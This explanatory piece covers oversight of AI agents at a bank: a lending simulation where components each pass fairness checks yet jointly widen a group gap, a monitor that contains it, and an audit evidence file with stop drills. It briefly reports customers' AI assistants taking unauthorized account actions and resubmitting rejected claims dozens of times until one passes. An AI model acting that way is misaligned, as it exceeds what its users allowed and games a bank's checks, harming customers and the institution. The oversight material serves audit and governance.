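A bank can monitor each agent carefully and still miss harm that the agents cause together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show how this could happen in lending by simulating 200 components that decide on credit applications from two groups. The groups were equally creditworthy, but one had "thin files", meaning few records, so the components could estimate its creditworthiness less precisely.

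In the formal version of their argument, each component calculates a cautious score,

score = estimate − λ × *s*,

where *s* is the uncertainty of the estimate and λ is how strongly the component avoids uncertainty. It approves everyone whose score is above its threshold. The simulation set the estimation noise at 0.30 for people with full records and 0.65 for those with thin files. With λ at 0.3, its average starting value, the formula deducts about 0.09 from the first group's scores and 0.20 from the second's. If λ rose to 1, it would deduct 0.30 and 0.65.

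Each component had to treat applicants with the same risk estimate equally, and all of them passed this check every time. But they also all became more cautious in response to the same information about losses on the bank's loans. Over 400 time steps, the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, on average across 20 runs. The limit for the whole population was 5 points.

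In a second version, a monitor tracked the gap itself. Whenever the gap exceeded the limit, the system reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and corrected the behaviour of the others in proportion to the excess. The gap stayed at 0.052.

The simulated components were simple decision rules, not language models, and the monitor could measure the gap exactly and act on it at once. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues do not expect the size of the effect to carry over to a real bank. The unfairness also doesn't require 200 components, since a single scorecard that penalised uncertainty in this way would disadvantage people with thin credit files too. The simulation's contribution is to show one way that many systems can drift in the same direction while each still passes its own test.

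A bank's agents could produce a similar result by acting one after another. Suppose a customer needs favourable decisions from three systems, and each system favours 90% of established customers and 80% of new ones. If the decisions are independent, 73% of established customers and 51% of new ones get all three. The gap is ten percentage points in each system but 22 across all three, and none of the three systems' owners would see the larger gap.

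The bank should therefore compare final outcomes across customer groups, using at least the data it already holds, such as how long each person has been a customer. Its inventory, which already links each agent to its language model, should also show which agents share a data source or a score. Someone senior must be responsible for the combined result, because the owner of the dispute agent cannot correct a fraud score that belongs to another department.

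### Customers' own agents

Customers may also use AI assistants to deal with the bank. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC uses the term "channel risk" for the danger from outside agents that use a bank's channels. FedScoop reports that members of Congress are worried about outside agents that took unauthorized actions in consumers' accounts. One senator warned that agents able to search for risk could start a run on banks.

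Customers' AI assistants can put unusual pressure on the dispute agent. An assistant could reword a rejected claim 50 times in a minute until one version succeeds. A fault in a popular assistant could also affect many customers at once. If the assistant misread a new card fee as fraud and filed a claim for each of 20,000 customers, the bank would receive two months of disputes in a day.

The bank cannot switch off a customer's assistant, but it can control its own channels. It can limit how often anyone may resubmit a claim, group claims with the same wording, and require the customer to confirm a claim in person or through the bank's app. It should also be able to close the channel to one assistant without locking that assistant's users out of their accounts.

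### The evidence file

An examiner or auditor who did not take part in the approval should be able to follow it from the documents. The table lists what the file for the dispute agent should contain.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What may the agent do, and who is responsible? | Inventory entry, risk tier and the signatures for both |
| Why did the bank approve it? | Release limits dated before the tests, and all results, including failures |
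| What enforces its limits? | Current settings and the results of attempts to break them |
| What has changed since the approval? | Each change, who approved it and which tests they repeated |
| How does the bank know that it still works? | Monitoring reports, alarms and what staff did about each one |
| Can the bank stop it? | Date, times and faults found in each drill |
| What has gone wrong? | Incidents, the customers affected and how the bank put things right |

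An auditor should be able to trace an error through the bank's records. Suppose the agent wrongly blocked a customer's second card on 3 March. The log gives the version of the instructions the agent was using. The change record shows that this version went live on 1 March, and the test results show that nobody tried it on customers with two cards. The incident record should then show when staff noticed the error, whether they looked for other customers harmed since 1 March, and what they changed. If any of these records is missing or can't be matched to the others, the auditor has found a weakness in the bank's controls as well as in the agent.

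The auditor can also start from a promise, such as the $20,000 cap, and ask for the software setting that enforces it, the latest test of that setting, and an example of a day when the agent reached the cap.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that an institution can adopt all the documents without putting them into practice, and they call for independent assessment. An auditor can ask to see a change the bank rejected or a release it delayed because of a test. The auditor can also ask the employee on duty to stop the agent while the auditor watches.
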